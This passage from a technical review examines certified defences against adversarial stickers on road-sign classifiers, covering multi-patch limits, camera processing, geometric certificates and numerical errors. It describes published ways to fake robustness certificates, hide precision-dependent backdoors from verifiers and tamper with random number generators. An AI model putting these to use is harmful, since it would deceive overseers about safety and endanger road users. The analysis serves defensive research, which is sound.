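Allowing a second small patch looks like the most modest of these extensions. A single mask is enough to hide everything the attacker changed with one patch, but hiding two patches may take a pair of masks. The first round of PatchCleanser therefore has to try every pair, and the second round has to test each pair that gives a disagreeing label by adding every further pair. Certified recovery then requires the right label under combinations of up to four masks, as Zhou and colleagues note in the MRCert paper.

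With 36 masks, the number of different combinations of one, two, three or four masks is

36 + 630 + 7,140 + 58,905 = 66,711.

That is about 100 times the 666 predictions needed for one patch. (The count is 82,251 if masks can repeat, but the extra images are duplicates because applying the same mask twice changes nothing.) Certifying one sign at 30 pictures a second would take about two million network runs per second.

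Extra masks hide more of the image, and faster computers would not change that. Two 9 by 9 pixel masks can hide up to 16% of a 32 by 32 crop, and four can hide up to 32%. Four masks whose edges start at pixels 5 and 15 in each direction cover a 19 by 19 square near the centre, except for a cross one pixel wide. On a speed limit sign, they would leave little of the number visible.

Part of this loss is unavoidable for any defence, with or without masks. Suppose two pictures differ only in their digits, one showing a 30 and the other an 80, and four patches can cover every pixel where they differ. One attacker can use two of the patches to make part of the 30 match the 80, and another can use the other two to make the rest of the 80 match the 30. Both end up with the same picture. A classifier can give that picture only one label, so at most one of the original signs can have a certificate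 for its correct label.

Four 5 by 5 patches can cover a block of 10 by 10 pixels, which may be enough to cover an entire digit on a small crop. The six two-digit speed limits in GTSRB all end in zero and differ only in the first digit. If the block covers that digit, at most one of six otherwise identical pictures can have a correct certificate against two 5 by 5 patches.

Certified accuracy on photographs falls quickly when a second patch is allowed. Zhou and colleagues point out that the condition for their round-trip certificate, which covers a clean image and all its patched versions, is equivalent to PatchCURE's condition for two patches, so their results also give certified accuracy against two patches. The table compares these figures with PatchCURE's certified accuracy against one patch, in percent. All images were 224 pixels wide, and ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished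 ImageNet classes.

| Images | Patch width | One patch | Two patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 16 pixels | 63.5 | 38.7 |
| ImageNet | 32 pixels | 53.4 | 15.6 |
| ImageNette | 16 pixels | 97.2 | 87.4 |
| ImageNette | 32 pixels | 93.7 | 66.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 pixels | 90.0 | 63.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 80.9 | 28.2 |

Neither PatchCURE nor the voting defence in the comparison could certify any picture against two patches, each 48 pixels wide. On a 32 by 32 crop, that corresponds to two stickers, each about seven pixels wide.

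Most of the certificates for ImageNette still held against the smaller patches, probably because its classes look so different that a picture remains recognizable with several parts missing. Zhou and colleagues did not test road signs. Stop and yield signs may be similarly robust, but speed-limit signs are unlikely to be.

Voting over columns has the same problem. With columns four pixels wide, a sticker five pixels wide touches eight of the 32 columns, so two stickers at least three pixels apart horizontally can touch 16. Changing those 16 votes could turn even a unanimous vote into a tie. Certification would require a lead of more than 32 votes, which is impossible with 32 columns.

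### The case for a stated limit

Certification researchers can reply that every proof has to leave some changes out. If the threat model contained all possible images, only a classifier that always gives the same label could satisfy it. Xiang and colleagues point out that defences against norm-bounded changes need to know the type and size of the change in advance, just as theirs needs an estimate of the patch size. Within the stated limit, their guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, an assurance that empirical defences don't offer.

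Tests of empirical defences support that argument. Chiang and colleagues broke two patch defences by designing attacks that took them into account. Zimmer and colleagues tried adversarial training and two kinds of image smoothing against simulated infrared patterns. These defences only reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to between 62% and 68%. Ma and colleagues tested three programs that look for patches and remove them. The imitation stop signs still succeeded 83%, 58% and 44% of the time, and with the program that stopped the most attacks, the detector found only 4% of genuine signs.

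Outside its threat model, a certified defence has no more of a guarantee than a heuristic does, and a heuristic made for the particular attack may work better. Zimmer and colleagues built a detector that counts the separate shapes in a picture of a sign, because their infrared attack patterns add many. It missed about 2% of attacked images from a stationary camera and 25% from a moving car. They apparently chose the thresholds using the same images, so the results may be optimistic. An attacker could also try patterns with fewer shapes. Even so, these tests provide more evidence about infrared light than any patch certificate does.

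Researchers can also extend certificates to shapes other than the square. The PatchCleanser paper analyzes attackers who may use two patches or any rectangle of a given area. Chiang and colleagues trained networks to resist square patches, then computed new certificates for other shapes. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for patches of 25 pixels. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits.

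| Images | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3 | 25.1 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 30.7 |
| MNIST | 59.7 | 50.9 | 32.4 | 53.6 | 55.2 |

The rectangle column gives the worst result among rectangles of several proportions, some with slightly more than 25 pixels. Chiang and colleagues call the transfer surprisingly good, which is mostly true on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the network lost almost half its certified accuracy against lines. Speed limits are also read from digits, so the MNIST result is a reason for caution about road signs.

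The network's robustness transferred to other shapes in these tests, but the square certificates covered only shapes that fit inside the square. The program had to run a new calculation for every other shape. A car that checks only squares therefore has no guarantee against a line too long to fit inside the square, even if its network might resist one. Not every method transfers this well. The certified accuracy of column voting fell almost to zero for long horizontal strips.

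A certificate can avoid assumptions about shape by limiting only the number of changed pixels, wherever they are. It then covers multiple stickers, lines and irregular outlines. For ten changed pixels on CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 25.6% with interval bounds, while an earlier method by Levine and Feizi reached 45.0%. But ten pixels are only about 1% of a CIFAR-10 image, too few to cover even a single 5 by 5 sticker, which changes 25 pixels.

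ObjectSeeker is a masking defence for object detectors. According to the survey by Xiang and colleagues, it can generate masks that remove an entire patch without knowing the patch's shape or size, and it loses only about 1% of clean performance. This is good evidence that a certified defence need not assume a square patch. But its guarantee covers only patches that hide an object from the detector, not attacks that make the detector mislabel a sign it has found or report a sign where none exists. The defence also needs a mask that removes everything the attacker changed while leaving enough of the object to detect, and no mask can do this when the attacker's light covers the whole face of a sign.

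## What viewpoint and camera processing do to the guarantee

Even a single square sticker can fall outside a patch certificate because of how the camera photographs it. The certificate covers only patches within a limit measured in pixels of the classifier's input, but an attacker cuts a sticker to a size in centimetres. The viewing angle, the crop and several image-processing steps determine which pixels the sticker changes, and each can enlarge that region.

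### From pixels to centimetres

If a crop N pixels wide covers C centimetres at the sign, a patch p pixels wide corresponds to

p × C / N

centimetres. If a sign 75 cm wide fits the crop exactly, the limit that Saxena and colleagues used on GTSRB, 5 pixels out of 32, corresponds to 11.7 cm.

If a certificate covers a patch five pixels wide, a real sticker has to be smaller than that to be covered, because its edges rarely line up with pixel boundaries. A sticker exactly five pixels wide usually changes part of a sixth pixel. Only a sticker at most four pixels wide stays within five pixels wherever it sits.

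Rotating a square sticker increases the patch size needed to cover it, because the permitted patch is an upright square. A sticker turned by 45 degrees needs a patch 1.4 times as wide as the sticker, and a 10-degree tilt needs one 16% wider. The table gives the widest square sticker that a five-pixel limit covers on a 75 cm sign.

| Width the crop covers | Upright, aligned with the pixels | Upright, any position | Turned 45 degrees, any position |
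|---|---|---|---|
| 60 cm (cuts off the sign's edges) | 9.4 cm | 7.5 cm | 5.3 cm |
| 75 cm (exact fit) | 11.7 cm | 9.4 cm | 6.6 cm |
| 90 cm (leaves a margin) | 14.1 cm | 11.3 cm | 8.0 cm |

A looser crop lets the certificate cover a larger sticker, but it shows the sign in less detail. A 9-pixel mask also hides 25 cm of the sign instead of 21 cm, which makes certification harder.

The physical distance a pixel represents also depends on the size of the sign. American stop signs are 24, 36 or 48 inches wide, according to *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for patch attacks on road signs. When the crop fits the sign exactly, five pixels correspond to 9.5 cm on the smallest sign and 19 cm on the largest. The classifier cannot tell a sign's size from the crop alone, so a claim in centimetres has to name the smallest sign it covers.

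Perspective adds a smaller error. If a 75 cm sign stands 5 metres away, turned 45 degrees to the camera, its nearer side looks larger than its farther side. An 11.7 cm sticker on the nearer edge then fills about 5.5 pixels of the crop's width instead of 5.

### As the car approaches

In the full camera frame, a sticker grows as the car approaches. In the Qualcomm example by Lazar and colleagues, a sign 200 metres away may fill only 10 pixels. By proportion, the same sign would fill 40 pixels at 50 metres and 200 at 10 metres. Between those two distances, an 11.7 cm sticker on a 75 cm sign would grow from 6 pixels to 31. A defence that applies masks to the full frame could make them large enough to cover the sticker at 10 metres, but a mask that size would hide most of the sign at 50 metres.

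Cropping and resizing cancel this growth only if the detector's box fits the sign equally well at every distance. At 100 metres the sign is 20 pixels wide, and a box that cuts off two pixels on each side enlarges the sticker from 5 to 6.25 pixels in the crop. At 10 metres the same two-pixel error enlarges it only to 5.1 pixels. They also fail to cancel the growth when the sign is partly outside the frame, because the crop then contains only the visible part.

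The sticker may also affect where the detector draws the box. If the box moves by one pixel, values can change all over the crop, and a patch certificate does not cover those changes. The guarantee would then not apply, even to a sticker well under the size limit.

### Pixels beyond the sticker's edge

In defining a patch attack, Xiang and colleagues assume that their threat model covers photographs of a scene with a printed patch attached. This holds only if every pixel outside the patch keeps the value it would have had without the patch. Camera processing breaks that condition because it mixes neighbouring pixels, and sometimes pixels across the whole picture.

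Nobody appears to have measured the effect for a certified defence, so the following estimates are based on how the steps work. A step that computes each pixel from others at most r pixels away widens a changed region by up to r pixels on each side, and this widening adds up over successive steps.

| Step | How far a change can spread | Would a wider mask restore the guarantee? |
|---|---|---|
| Lens blur | Mostly a few camera pixels, with faint traces farther away | Only approximately |
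| Demosaicing, which fills in the two colours each sensor pixel did not record | 1 or 2 camera pixels with simple filters | Yes |
| Sharpening | The filter's reach, 2 camera pixels for a 5 by 5 filter | Yes |
| Automatic exposure | The whole frame | No |
| JPEG compression | Up to 7 pixels in brightness and about 15 in colour | Yes, but the mask may hide most of a small sign |
| Video compression | No fixed limit, and possibly into later frames | Not in general |
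| Resizing | About 1 crop pixel when shrinking by averaging, more when enlarging | Yes |

JPEG usually encodes brightness in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so a change to one pixel can alter its entire block. It often stores colour at half the resolution, which also spreads changes. Video compression predicts blocks from neighbouring blocks and earlier frames, so a change can spread to other blocks and later frames. A system that passes uncompressed frames to the classifier avoids these effects.

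Lens blur has no sharp limit. Suppose it spreads light in a Gaussian pattern with a standard deviation of one camera pixel, and a long sticker edge changes from black to white. The brightness changes by about 40 of 255 steps one pixel beyond the edge, about 6 steps at two pixels, and about a third of a step at three, which can still alter a value when the camera rounds it.

These camera pixels matter more when the sign is farther away. The next table assumes that demosaicing and sharpening each spread a change by two camera pixels, and that software then shrinks the crop to 32 pixels by averaging. It leaves out blur, exposure and compression. The sign is 75 cm wide and fits the crop, the sticker is upright and 11.7 cm wide, and the masks start five pixels apart.

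| Sign's width in the frame | Approximate distance | Width changed in the crop | Mask width needed | Widest sticker that 9-pixel masks cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 62 m | 14 pixels | 18 pixels | None |
| 64 pixels | 31 m | 10 pixels | 14 pixels | None |
| 128 pixels | 16 m | 8 pixels | 12 pixels | 4.7 cm |
| 256 pixels | 8 m | 7 pixels | 11 pixels | 7.0 cm |

At 16 metres, the masks used on GTSRB would therefore guarantee protection only against a sticker less than half as wide as the simple conversion suggests. Widening the masks to 12 pixels would extend the guarantee to the full suggested width, but each mask would hide 14% of the crop instead of 8%. At 62 metres, each mask would have to hide 32%.

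Signs narrower than 32 pixels fare worse because the software has to enlarge them. If linear interpolation doubles the size of a 16-pixel-wide sign, the resizing alone can turn a nominal five-pixel sticker into a ten-pixel change.

Automatic exposure affects the whole image, so no mask can contain its effect. Zimmer and colleagues note that cameras ideally adjust exposure and white balance to keep pictures similarly bright, and they model an exposure adjustment as a change in lightness over the whole image. A small sticker has little influence on exposure. At 20 metres it covers about 0.01% of a two-megapixel frame. If the camera weighted all pixels equally, changing the sticker from black to white would change a pixel value of 200 elsewhere in the frame by less than 0.1. The effect would be larger if the camera metered mainly the area around the sign.

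Software that adjusts brightness within the crop can do more harm. A sticker covering 25 of the 1,024 pixels can shift the crop's average brightness by about six steps. If the software subtracts this average, every pixel outside the sticker shifts by the same amount. The L2 norm of that change is about 1.3, more than the largest radius that smoothing can certify at σ = 0.25 with 100,000 copies.

The remedy is to mask the crop before adjusting its brightness. If a mask removes the sticker before the software calculates the average, the sticker cannot affect the result. In principle, masking first would also work for demosaicing, sharpening and resizing. A defence could mask regions of the raw sensor data and process each masked copy separately, but it would have to repeat the camera processing up to 666 times. Lens blur and exposure would still be a problem because they act before there are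 any data to mask.

A certificate could account for the faint changes a sticker causes elsewhere in the photograph if it covered both an arbitrary patch and a small norm-bounded change to the rest of the image. Shua and colleagues knew of no defence that handled patch and norm-bounded attackers together. In most photographs these faint changes probably would not alter the label, since an attacker can control them only through the sticker, but no patch certificate guarantees this.

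### Certificates for a moving camera

Moving the camera changes almost every pixel, even without a sticker. A norm limit large enough to include these changes would also include countless pictures that no camera movement could produce. Geometric certificates avoid this by describing the change with a few parameters:

A(x) = {T(x, κ) : κ in B}.

T is the transformation, κ contains its parameters, such as an angle, and B is the permitted range.

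DeepG, which Mislav Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019, applies this idea to transformations within the picture plane, such as rotation. It bounds each pixel's value as a function of the transformation's parameters, such as the angle of rotation. Separate ranges for each pixel would be much looser, because they would allow one pixel to take its value at 2 degrees while its neighbour takes its value at 5.

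*TSS* (2020) instead applies randomized smoothing to the parameters. For brightness, the program classifies copies with random brightness shifts and takes a vote. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the winning label gets 97.7% of the vote, the formula for R gives a certified shift of 0.2 in either direction, provided no pixel value is cut off at black or white. Rotation is harder because turning a picture twice blurs it more than turning it once, and the certificate must allow for this difference. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, *TSS* reports a certified accuracy of 30.4%, compared with 37.8% accuracy under its strongest random search for a harmful rotation. *TSS* also covers combinations such as rotation with a brightness change.

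Neither approach, as described, models what happens when a camera sees a sign from a new position. For a flat surface, a homography does. It is a mapping between two views of the same plane that sends a point (u₀, v₀) in the first picture to

u = (h₁₁u₀ + h₁₂v₀ + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u₀ + h₃₂v₀ + h₃₃)

in the second, with a similar formula for v. The division produces perspective, so the nearer side of a turned sign looks larger. The camera's rotation and movement, its focal length and the position of the plane determine all nine coefficients.

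Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, used this formula to certify networks against camera movement. As the camera turns, each pixel of the new picture takes its value from a point that moves along a curve in the original, so a pixel might go from black to white to grey. Their program samples the pixel's value at several angles and fits straight-line segments above and below the samples.

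These lines could still miss a peak between two samples, so the program calculates how fast the value can change. If the value cannot change by more than 2 per degree, and two samples 0.1 degrees apart are equal, it can rise by at most 0.1 between them. The program moves the lines outwards until they contain every possible value. A verifier then checks whether any picture within these limits could get a different label.

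Durand and colleagues tested networks from a verification competition on 100 images from each of three datasets. The table gives the percentage of images certified for each movement.

| Movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll, up to 5 degrees | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch, up to 5 degrees | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw, up to 5 degrees | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward, up to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways, up to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
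| Vertical, up to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

No GTSRB image received a certificate for any movement. Filling the empty borders with reflected image content instead of black did not change this result. The lack of certificates does not prove that the networks would have misread every sign, because 178 checks timed out and the limits on the pixel values may include pictures that no camera could take. Durand and colleagues point out that these networks also lack robustness to simpler norm-bounded changes.

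The test also differs from how a car views a sign. Based on the paper's figures, a yaw of 5 degrees appears to shift the picture by up to about 13% of its width. In a car, a detector would draw a new box around the sign, which would remove most of that shift. The formulas for forward, sideways and vertical movement describe a horizontal surface, such as a road or runway, seen by a level camera. In these formulas, moving sideways shears the picture, whereas an upright sign facing the camera would mainly change position in the picture. The background visible in the corners of a crop also moves differently from the sign when the camera changes position. These results are therefore weak evidence of how often a properly cropped sign would keep its label.

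The method suits a runway better. Durand and colleagues tested a classifier that reports whether a runway is visible, which could inform a pilot's decision to continue an approach. They could certify only 16% of the test images for 10 cm movements and 1% for 1-degree rotations. An aircraft on approach exceeds both limits almost immediately. The classifier had no robustness training, and such training might raise these figures.

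Smaller ranges are easier to certify. On MNIST, 76% of images were certified for a yaw of up to 1 degree, 25% for up to 5 degrees, and none for up to 10 degrees. Splitting a wide range into small intervals can help, but each interval needs its own check.

Unlike rotation, scene changes such as faded paint and snow have no simple formula. Some researchers certify robustness to them within an image generator's internal representation, but this requires training data for each kind of change. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for this data by using models that represent images and text as vectors in a shared space. Two text prompts define a direction of change, and the method calculates exactly where along it the label switches. In one example, a picture of gyoza, a dumpling, keeps its label as it becomes more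 triangular, up to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, where the label changes to "samosa".

The same technique could describe a stop sign that gradually fades. But the certificate covers a path of vectors, and photographs of fading signs may not follow that path. The technique would therefore be useful for finding weaknesses, but it would not guarantee that faded signs are read correctly.

### A new viewpoint and a sticker together

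None of these methods certifies against a viewpoint change and an arbitrary sticker together, and no published method appears to. Separate certificates for the same picture do not cover the combination, because the patch certificate applies only to the original view and the geometric certificate applies only to the sign without a sticker.

The two proofs could in principle be combined. If a geometric verifier proved that all 666 of PatchCleanser's masked copies kept the correct label at every viewpoint in a range, PatchCleanser's proof would apply at each of those viewpoints. It would then cover every sticker that, together with any change spreading beyond its edge, stayed within the permitted patch size in all those views.

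The checks would take too long with current tools. Durand and colleagues report that verification took about 89 minutes on average for GTSRB. At that rate, 666 checks would take 41 days for one picture and one kind of movement. The networks they tested received no certificates even with the whole sign visible, so hiding parts of it would hardly help.

### Tests with rendered and printed patches

Realistic tests can show how defences perform under conditions that no certificate covers. The REAP benchmark contains 14,651 signs in street photographs from around the world. For each sign, Hingun and colleagues calculated how to fit a digital patch to the sign's angle and adjust the patch's contrast and brightness to the scene. To check the method, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a patch. They placed the patch's corners more accurately by modelling perspective than by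 only moving and scaling the patch.

They compared attacks on these photographs with attacks on a simple simulation that pasted synthetic signs onto backgrounds. An attack succeeded if the detector then missed or mislabeled a sign it had found before. The table gives success rates in percent for one detector, Faster R-CNN, with signs grouped into 11 classes by shape and size.

| Patch | Normal training, simulation | Normal training, REAP | Adversarial training, simulation | Adversarial training, REAP |
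|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 by 10 inches | 73.1 | 39.2 | 43.9 | 5.1 |
| 10 by 20 inches | 88.3 | 56.1 | 77.3 | 23.5 |
| Two of 10 by 20 inches | 99.6 | 82.0 | 98.8 | 53.6 |

Realistic rendering made the attacks less effective, and lighting mattered more than perspective. Without the lighting adjustment, the attack success rate against Faster R-CNN rose by 14 percentage points. A patch certificate therefore allows for more change inside the patch than an attacker can make under real lighting and with real cameras, but for too little change outside it.

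Hingun and colleagues designed one patch for each class of sign, so these success rates are not worst cases. Designing a separate small patch for each sign raised the success rate against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%.

REAP tested only adversarial training as a defence, so its published results provide no direct evidence about certified defences. Even the smallest REAP patch, at 10 inches, would exceed the GTSRB limit. It would span 6.7 pixels of a 32-pixel crop on a 48-inch stop sign and 13.3 pixels on a 24-inch sign. It is unclear whether anyone has since tested a certified defence on REAP or a similar benchmark.

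The closest physical test uses redesigned signs. In *RED*, Yang (2024) gave each sign a background of coloured squares so that even a small part would identify it. The classifier voted over small visible parts of the image, following Levine and Feizi's derandomized smoothing. Yang printed eight signs on 16-by-18-inch boards and photographed each about 50 times in different places, weather and light. With a rectangular patch covering 30% of the image, accuracy was 95% for the printed American designs and 99% for the German ones, compared with 63% and 87% on dataset images of ordinary signs.

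These figures are accuracies under particular attacks, and Yang did not report certificates. The paper does not state whether the attack patches were printed or added to the photographs. Its tables give the voting defence's accuracy on clean GTSRB images as both 84% and 96%. The printed test used only a few kinds of sign and compared them with dataset photographs instead of printed ordinary signs, so the redesign may not explain the whole improvement.

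No published test appears to have computed patch certificates on photographs of real signs with printed stickers. Saxena and colleagues list physical stickers as future work. A useful first experiment would be to photograph a sign with and without a sticker from a fixed camera, then count the pixels that change beyond the sticker's edge. Repeated photographs of the clean sign would show how much of the change is ordinary camera noise. REAP's 44 pairs might provide some of this evidence if the camera did not move between shots.

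## Errors in how the certificate is computed

A certificate can be false even when the attacker stays within the threat model. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, noise with exactly the right distribution, and a deployed network identical to the certified one. In practice, computers round numbers, smoothing programs estimate the vote from a sample, and engineers convert the finished network to run on a vehicle's chip. Each of these can allow a permitted change to alter the label despite the certificate.

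### Rounding

Computers usually run networks in floating point, a number format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits. In the common 32-bit version, adding 1 to 2^24 gives 2^24, because the format has no room for the last digit. As a result, (2^24 + 1) - 2^24 gives 0, while (2^24 - 2^24) + 1 gives 1. A network's scores come from many long sums, so they can also depend on the order of the additions.

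Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for wrong labels just inside certified radii. They began with linear classifiers, where a simple formula gives the exact distance from an image to the nearest wrong label. They moved each image by almost exactly that distance and then tried thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. On classifiers that separate two handwritten digits, the attack succeeded on up to 23% of images. In one case, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the change that produced the wrong label measured 333.6087764918924. Because that measurement is also rounded, Jin and colleagues repeated the test with a safe upper bound on the size of the change, and the highest success rate fell to 0.16%.

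They also tested two verifiers for neural networks. For each image, they found a change that altered the label, then checked whether the verifier would certify the image with exactly that size of change as the limit. β-CROWN, which uses bound propagation, wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images. A verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, an exact search method, wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671. The networks were very small, and computing the sizes of the changes again involved rounding. The rates also apply only to limits right at the boundary, so they don't show how often a verifier errs at a limit chosen in advance.

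Dániel Zombori and colleagues hid a backdoor in a network by exploiting numerical errors in a verifier's optimization software. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) reports that this earlier attack fooled three of eight verifier set-ups, all three of which used optimization.

Conservative methods have some protection from numerical error because they underestimate robustness. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) compares two verifiers on 32 test images and on altered versions of them near the limit of what could be certified. The exact verifier, MIPVerify, certified all of them. The conservative one, CROWN, certified 29 of the originals and none of the altered versions.

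Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, shows that this protection can fail. The method Murray tested calculates a limit on how fast a network's scores can change, and certifies an image if the winning label's lead is too large for any change within a given radius to overturn. Murray attacked a version that calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness. On three normally trained networks, this version issued false certificates for radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. These errors are harmless for ordinary image files, because the smallest possible change in brightness is about 0.004. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, Murray attacked certified test images and found no false certificates.

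Lower precision makes the problem worse. When the same networks ran in 16-bit floating point, the false certificates had radii of about 0.0004 to 0.009. The upper end is more than two brightness steps in one colour value.

Someone who controls the weights can also make rounding errors large on purpose. Murray added a million to every neuron in a network's last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two almost cancel, but in floating point they leave large rounding errors. The network's accuracy on handwritten digits fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the program still certified 9,549 of 10,000 images. Murray found ordinary 8-bit images that disproved 24 of those certificates. On CIFAR-10, the same method produced at least 370 false certificates, or 7.9%.

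Jin and colleagues propose calculating a range for the radius, rounding its lower end down and its upper end up, and reporting the lower end. On random linear classifiers, this reduced their attack's success rate from about 50% to zero. Murray's repair subtracts a proven limit on the rounding error from the winning label's lead. In 32-bit arithmetic, it lowered certified accuracy from 95.4% to 95.2% on handwritten digits and from 36.0% to 17.0% on CIFAR-10. Extra measurements in high precision before deployment raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 27.5%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the repaired method could not certify any inputs.

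### Noise that reveals the original pixel

Randomized smoothing also has a rounding problem. Its proof relies on the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies of two similar images. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, point out that rounding can leave a trace of the original pixel value in each noisy copy, which a classifier can use to distinguish the two distributions.

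The simplest example is a classifier for a single pixel. It subtracts 210/255 from the noisy value, adds it back and checks whether the result equals the noisy value. Noisy copies of a pixel with the value 210/255 almost always pass, but those of a black pixel pass only 46% of the time. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the program certifies a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though the black pixel is only 0.82 away and gets the other label.

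Voráček and Hein extended the idea to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, sorted into two groups. Their classifier had a certified accuracy of 100% at a radius of 3, although a change of size 1 or less could alter the label of each image. They warn that a company could add such a component to an ordinary network to fake certificates on a known test set. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software recognized emissions tests.

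Their repair draws each noisy pixel value directly from a fixed grid, with probabilities calculated precisely in advance, so no rounding trace remains. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 60.0% with the repair and 60.2% with the standard method. Certifying an image took 9.82 seconds with the standard method. With the repair, it took 9.87 seconds if the program reused the same noise for all images and 31.7 seconds if it drew new noise each time. The nearly identical accuracy suggests, but does not prove, that ordinary classifiers do not rely on the trace.

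Jin and colleagues also reported breaking smoothing certificates for up to 21% of images. Voráček and Hein could not reproduce this. They suspect that some of the wrong labels were sampling errors, because the attack tried many altered images and accepted a simple majority vote as proof of a wrong label. Jin and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. At the noise level where the attack's success rate was highest, raising the number of copies from 100 to 10,000 reduced that rate from 21.1% to 4.8%.

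### One false certificate every 33 seconds

Even with perfect arithmetic, the lower bound on the vote share can be too high with probability up to α, usually 0.001. If a car issued 30 smoothing certificates a second, the expected number of false ones could be as high as

30 × 0.001 = 0.03 per second,

or one about every 33 seconds.

The actual rate of false certificates is probably lower. With 100,000 copies, the bound cannot exceed 0.99993, so it cannot be too high if the true share is above that. Even if the bound is too high, the certificate is false only if some change within the overstated radius alters the label, and the car's network may be more robust than the worst case behind the radius formula.

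The average limit of one false certificate every 33 seconds holds even if frames are not independent, but dependence affects how the errors cluster. Consecutive frames show the same sign with similar vote shares, so the risk of a false certificate may be close to α throughout one approach and zero throughout the next. Reusing the noise strengthens the dependence. Suppose a car photographs a sign 90 times in three seconds. With new noise for each frame, the chance of at least one false certificate is at most about 9%, and 90 false certificates in a row are practically impossible. With the same noise and identical frames, the chance of any false certificate is at most 0.1%, but if one is false, all 90 are.

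Storing the noise also creates a security risk, because the limit α applies only if the image does not depend on the noise. An attacker who has read the noise from the car's memory could search for an altered sign on which the copies made with that noise overstate the vote.

A smaller α is cheap in comparison. The table assumes 30 certificates a second at σ = 0.25 and a unanimous vote.

| α | At most one false certificate per | Largest radius with 100,000 copies | Copies needed for a radius of 0.95 |
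|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 33 seconds | 0.95 | 100,000 |
| 0.000001 | 9.3 hours | 0.91 | 200,000 |
| 0.000000001 | 386 days | 0.88 | 300,000 |

Sampling requires the most computation, since even the first row requires three million network runs a second. With only 1,000 copies, reducing α from 0.001 to one in a billion would shrink the largest radius from 0.62 to 0.51.

### Faulty random numbers

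The limit α also holds only if the noise has the right distribution. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, altered the random number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. In the strongest version, every noise value that should have been negative came out positive. Among CIFAR-10 images that kept the same label, this more than doubled the radius for 18%, shrank it for about 24%, and increased it 81-fold for one image. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the manipulation.

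The 81-fold increase looks large because the image's normal radius was very small. With the 10,000 copies used here, no radius could exceed 0.80, so the normal radius was below 0.01. An inflated radius may also still be correct, because the network may be more robust than the normal certificate shows. Dahiya and colleagues cite Cohen and colleagues' estimate that the chance of finding a harmful change is 17% at 1.5 times the certified radius and 53% at twice that radius.

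An attacker needs control of the random number generator, and anyone with that much access could probably replace the network too. Checking the finished noise as well as the generator's raw bits would help detect tampering. For example, noise that is always positive would fail a check that its average is close to zero.

### The network on the chip

Developers often verify a network on one computer and run it on another. Szász and colleagues built networks to show how much the outputs can differ between the two. One network contains a neuron that calculates 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, which gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. The result switches a backdoor on or off. A network of this kind labelled 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

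Another network's output depended on the order of the additions. With the same software on a graphics card, its accuracy was 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten together. None of the ten verifier set-ups in the study reliably detected the precision backdoor. Szász and colleagues conclude that bound propagation can cover a deployed network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as the deployment. This requires detailed knowledge of the deployment, which must also behave predictably.

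Unlike these deliberate backdoors, quantization is a routine engineering step, but it also changes the network. It replaces the network's numbers with less precise ones, often 8-bit integers, to save time and energy. If this can shift each score by up to d for any permitted image, the original certificate carries over only if the winning label's worst-case lead is larger than 2d. In the toy network used earlier to explain interval bounds, the guaranteed lead was 0.2, so a shift of less than 0.1 in each score would be safe. Proving that the shift stays below such a limit for every permitted image requires separate verification.

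Tools for this task are still limited. According to Murray, methods that bound the difference between a network and its quantized version assume exact arithmetic for both. Other tools check the network as a C program. Murray reports that these tools solve few of the problems in a 2025 benchmark by Edoardo Manino and colleagues, in which the networks have at most 170,000 parameters. Szász and colleagues consider fixed-point arithmetic a promising alternative because its rounding error has a known limit. A 2021 method by Haowen Lin and colleagues applies smoothing to networks that use only integers, but Voráček and Hein could not confirm that its proof is correct.

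Masking defences avoid much of this difficulty because their certificates depend only on the labels of the masked copies. If a car computes all 666 labels on its own chip, the certificate applies to the network on that chip. The proof still requires identical masked copies to get identical labels, which can fail, as with the network whose output changed with the number of images processed together.

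Compilation for the chip can also merge several operations into one or replace very small values with zero. Murray has extended the theory to cover replacement with zero but leaves merged operations and chip-specific routines to future work. Preprocessing can cause simpler mistakes. If software divides pixel values by 0.25 before they enter the network, a radius of 0.5 measured after this step is only 0.125 in the original image, so reporting it as 0.5 would overstate it fourfold.

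Retraining produces a new network, so the old certificates no longer apply, even if accuracy stays the same. When Saxena and colleagues retrained their smaller sign classifier with masks, its accuracy without a defence hardly changed, but its certified accuracy rose by more than 50 percentage points. An update could lower certified accuracy by as much, and an ordinary accuracy test would miss the drop.

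### Checking a certificate independently

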